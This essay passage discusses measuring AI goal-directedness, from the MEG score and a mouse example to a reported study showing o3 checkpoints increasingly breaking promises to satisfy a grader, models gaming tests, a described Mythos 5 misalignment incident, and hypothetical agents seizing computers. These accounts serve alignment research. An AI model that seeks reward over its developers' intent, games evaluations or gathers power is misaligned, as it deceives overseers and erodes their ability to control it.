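Suppose someone thinks that a system is trying to maximise U, a function that gives every outcome a value. The score, called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* or MEG, is

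MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1/n_D) ) ].

π describes how the system actually chooses. Each D is one of its decisions, Pa_D is the information it has at that point, and n_D is the number of options. Each π′ is a prediction of how a system with goal U would choose at some level of competence, assuming that its choices are otherwise as random as possible. E_π is the average over the system's actual behavior. The score is the amount by which the best of these predictions beats guessing at random.

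For a single decision, the predicted probability of an option is proportional to e raised to the power β × (the option's expected value). If β is 0, the system chooses at random. As β grows, it more reliably takes the best option.

MacDermott and colleagues work through the case of a mouse that sees cheese on its left or its right and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. Let getting the cheese be worth +1 and missing it −1. The best prediction has β = ln 2, which gives the cheese a probability of 2 / (2 + ½), or 0.8. Then:

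- the average log-probability of the mouse's moves under this prediction is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50;
- under blind guessing it is ln ½ = −0.69;
- the score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69.

With logarithms to base 2, the score of 0.19 becomes 0.28 bits per decision. An ideal code that uses the goal could therefore record 100 of the mouse's moves in about 72 bits instead of 100. The calculation is the same as for Dennett's frames of dots with 20 per cent noise. A goal with a positive score is a real pattern in his 1991 sense, if we ignore the bits needed to state the goal.

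### Goals with equal scores

The mouse also scores 0.19 for the goal of *avoiding* the cheese. Reversing the values and changing the sign of β leaves every prediction the same, so the hypothesis that the mouse wants the cheese and is fairly good at getting it scores the same as the hypothesis that it wants to avoid the cheese and is very bad at doing so. MacDermott and colleagues mention that the score could be made negative for any system that does worse than chance at the supposed goal. Dennett's method already rules out the second hypothesis, because it starts by assuming that the system is rational.

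Other ties remain under that assumption. If a lamp always hangs over the cheese, the mouse scores 0.19 both for wanting cheese and for wanting light, and it is equally competent under either interpretation. If someone starts hanging the lamp on a random side and the mouse still goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, its score for light falls to zero. The score describes behaviour only in the situations the observer has included, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that it can change a great deal outside them.

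In one experiment, an agent had to cross a small grid to a goal area while avoiding a cliff. As the area grew from one square to four, the score for the goal of reaching it fell, because the area became easier to reach by accident. But the score for whichever goal best fitted the agent's behaviour stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so it looked as if it wanted only those. Blocking them would show whether it also wanted the others.

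An observer also has to choose which outcomes count. Any system that never acts at random gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, much as the lectern perfectly fulfils its supposed desire to stay put. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that scoring a language model on the text it produces would not be very informative. The goal has to concern something the text affects, such as whether a program runs or a user changes her mind. If the observer leaves out what the system really aims at, the system's score may be misleadingly low.

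### Whether agents exist only for observers

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) take such choices to show that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On their view, a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. They ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any piece, and whether it wants to eat it now or secure it for later. Similarly, a tennis player may want to win, or to win in under an hour. They add that the calculations become unmanageable once agents respond to one another, as when two mice compete for the same cheese and one may be bluffing.

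Some contributors to the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss AI safety, draw a stronger conclusion from Dennett. They hold that nothing is an agent independently of an observer, and that when we call something an agent, we report only that somebody finds it convenient to model it as one.

Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a score measures fit, but how well a model fits a system is an objective matter. Two observers who choose the same variables will both get 0.19 for the mouse, whatever they hoped to find. Many finer questions also have answers, such as whether a tennis player wants just to win or to win within an hour. If she wants to finish within the hour, she will start taking risks when she is winning comfortably after 50 minutes. If she would act the same way under either goal in every situation, the good interpretations still share the claim that she wants to win.

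The stronger view is partly right, because whether a goal is *worth* attributing depends on how much effort it saves, and that varies between observers. Nozick's Martians might never bother to call anything an agent. But they could not make a rock an agent by modeling it as one, just as Dennett could not give his lectern desires by treating it as if it had them.

### What a chatbot is trying to do

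If a chatbot writes that it would love to see Venice, we shouldn't expect it to try to go there. The philosopher Keith Frankish explains this by describing a chatbot as a player in a *chat game*, whose replies are moves in the game and not sincere reports of what it thinks or wants. From the intentional stance, the goal we need to attribute to it is to make good moves, just as a chess computer's goal is to win.

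This interpretation is simple and predicts much of what an ordinary chatbot does, but it leaves open what counts as a good move. A good move might be the reply the user would like, the one the developers intend, or the one that would score highest in training. During training, an automated *grader* scores many of a model's answers and is supposed to reward what the developers intend. As long as it does, a model whose goal is to do what the developers intend will behave the same way as a model whose goal is to get a high score.

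Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate these goals. They studied saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents, using Slocum and colleagues' method for implanting false facts. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

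| | Grader rewards finishing, leadership prefers honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership prefers finishing |
|---|---|---|
| If the model follows the leadership | Keeps the promise | Breaks it |
| If the model follows the grader | Breaks it | Keeps it |
| If the model only wants to finish | Breaks it | Breaks it |
| **Early version: promises broken** | **40%** | **24%** |
| **Late version: promises broken** | **87%** | **9%** |

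The late version behaved much like a model that follows the grader. Its two copies differed by 78 percentage points, compared with 16 for the early version. A model whose only goal was to finish would have broken its promise in both cases.

Højmark and colleagues got similar results with preferences about coding style, such as whether to use double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model chose the grader's preference more often as training went on. When the documents instead gave conflicting preferences to two other parties, such as users and developers, its choices changed comparatively little over the same period. They also tested gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, and found an average shift towards the grader's preference of 33 percentage points in the ordinary model and 86 in a version that researchers had trained to cheat on tests for reward.

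### Breaking a tie or making a new pattern

The invented documents changed the models, so a sceptic could say that Højmark and colleagues created the pattern they found. A model that has just been trained on thousands of pages about graders may care about graders only because of that training.

There is some evidence for this worry. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking to well below its original level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent in general. But an effect that both sets share can't explain a difference between the copies. The documents alone also can't explain why the late version reacted much more strongly than the early one, since both received the same treatment. The late version must already have been more disposed to do what it thought the grader wanted.

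According to mild realism, that disposition is part of what it is to have the goal, even when no situation brings it out. The two interpretations had therefore fit the evidence equally well only because nobody had tested the cases where they disagree, and the experiment tested such cases. It was like moving the lamp away from the cheese. If the documents had taught the model to value the grader's approval, the experiment would have been more like training the mouse to like lamps. Højmark and colleagues tried to change only what the model believed about the grader, and comparing the two copies shows that they largely succeeded.

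Their method doesn't remove the trade-off between belief and desire. In a few transcripts they chose as illustrations, a model recognised the conflict as a test and sided with the users because it expected graders to reward that. Siding with the users therefore fits both a wish to serve them and a wish for reward combined with the belief that serving them will earn it. Implanting the belief through training instead of stating it in the prompt makes such second-guessing less likely but can't rule it out.

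The method also doesn't show why a model wants a high score. A model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or it might want approval to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding further changes to itself. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking. The two kinds of model would behave differently if they believed that the grader no longer had any influence over them, because a model that only wanted to protect another goal would then have no reason to keep pleasing the grader.

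### What "it does not seek power" asserts

Developers want to know about goals like these before they give a system more access. Suppose a company says its model does not seek power. For a mild realist, this means that the best interpretations of the model do not include the goal of gaining power. It implies that attributing this goal would not help predict what the model does when it could gain power, including in situations nobody has tested. The claim is already true or false, whatever tests the company has run.

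An instrumentalist treats the company's claim as advice to leave that goal out when predicting what the model will do, not as a statement of fact about the model. An instrumentalist can still make factual forecasts, such as that the model will not raise its own permissions during a certain job. If the model later takes control of a server, an instrumentalist would say that the advice was bad, while a mild realist would say that the claim had been false all along, unless something had since changed the model.

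Anthropic writes about Mythos 5 as a mild realist would. It says that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. The company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within the exercise's limits. On this account, the disposition was there before anyone tested for it. An instrumentalist, who treats the attribution of a goal as a tool for prediction, could agree that such a tool can be bad before anyone notices. But if that means the attribution would have predicted badly in untested situations, the instrumentalist has accepted the objective fact that matters to a mild realist, and denies only that Anthropic's sentence states it.

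The claim is much harder to support on the mild realist's reading. Suppose a model has 300 chances to gain power in tests and takes none. If its probability of taking each chance were 1 per cent, it would still have about a 5 per cent probability of taking none of the 300. So the tests give fairly good evidence that the true rate is below 1 per cent, but only in situations like the ones tested. At a rate of 1 per cent, a model with a million such chances would take about 10,000 of them.

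The claim is also ambiguous, because a system may seek power as an end or as a means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's choices can affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate state, the system appears at least as goal-directed towards that state as towards the outcome. For example, an agent might be able to complete a large project only by first gaining control of many computers. While gathering them, it would look at least as much like it wants computers as like it wants to complete the project.

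A mild realist would look for a situation in which the two goals would lead to different behavior. One such situation is the end of the project, when an agent that wanted the computers only as a means should be willing to give them up. If the two goals would lead to the same behavior in every situation, there may be no fact about which one the agent has. But both interpretations predict that the agent will try to take over computers during the project, and the people deciding how much access to give it can rely on that prediction.
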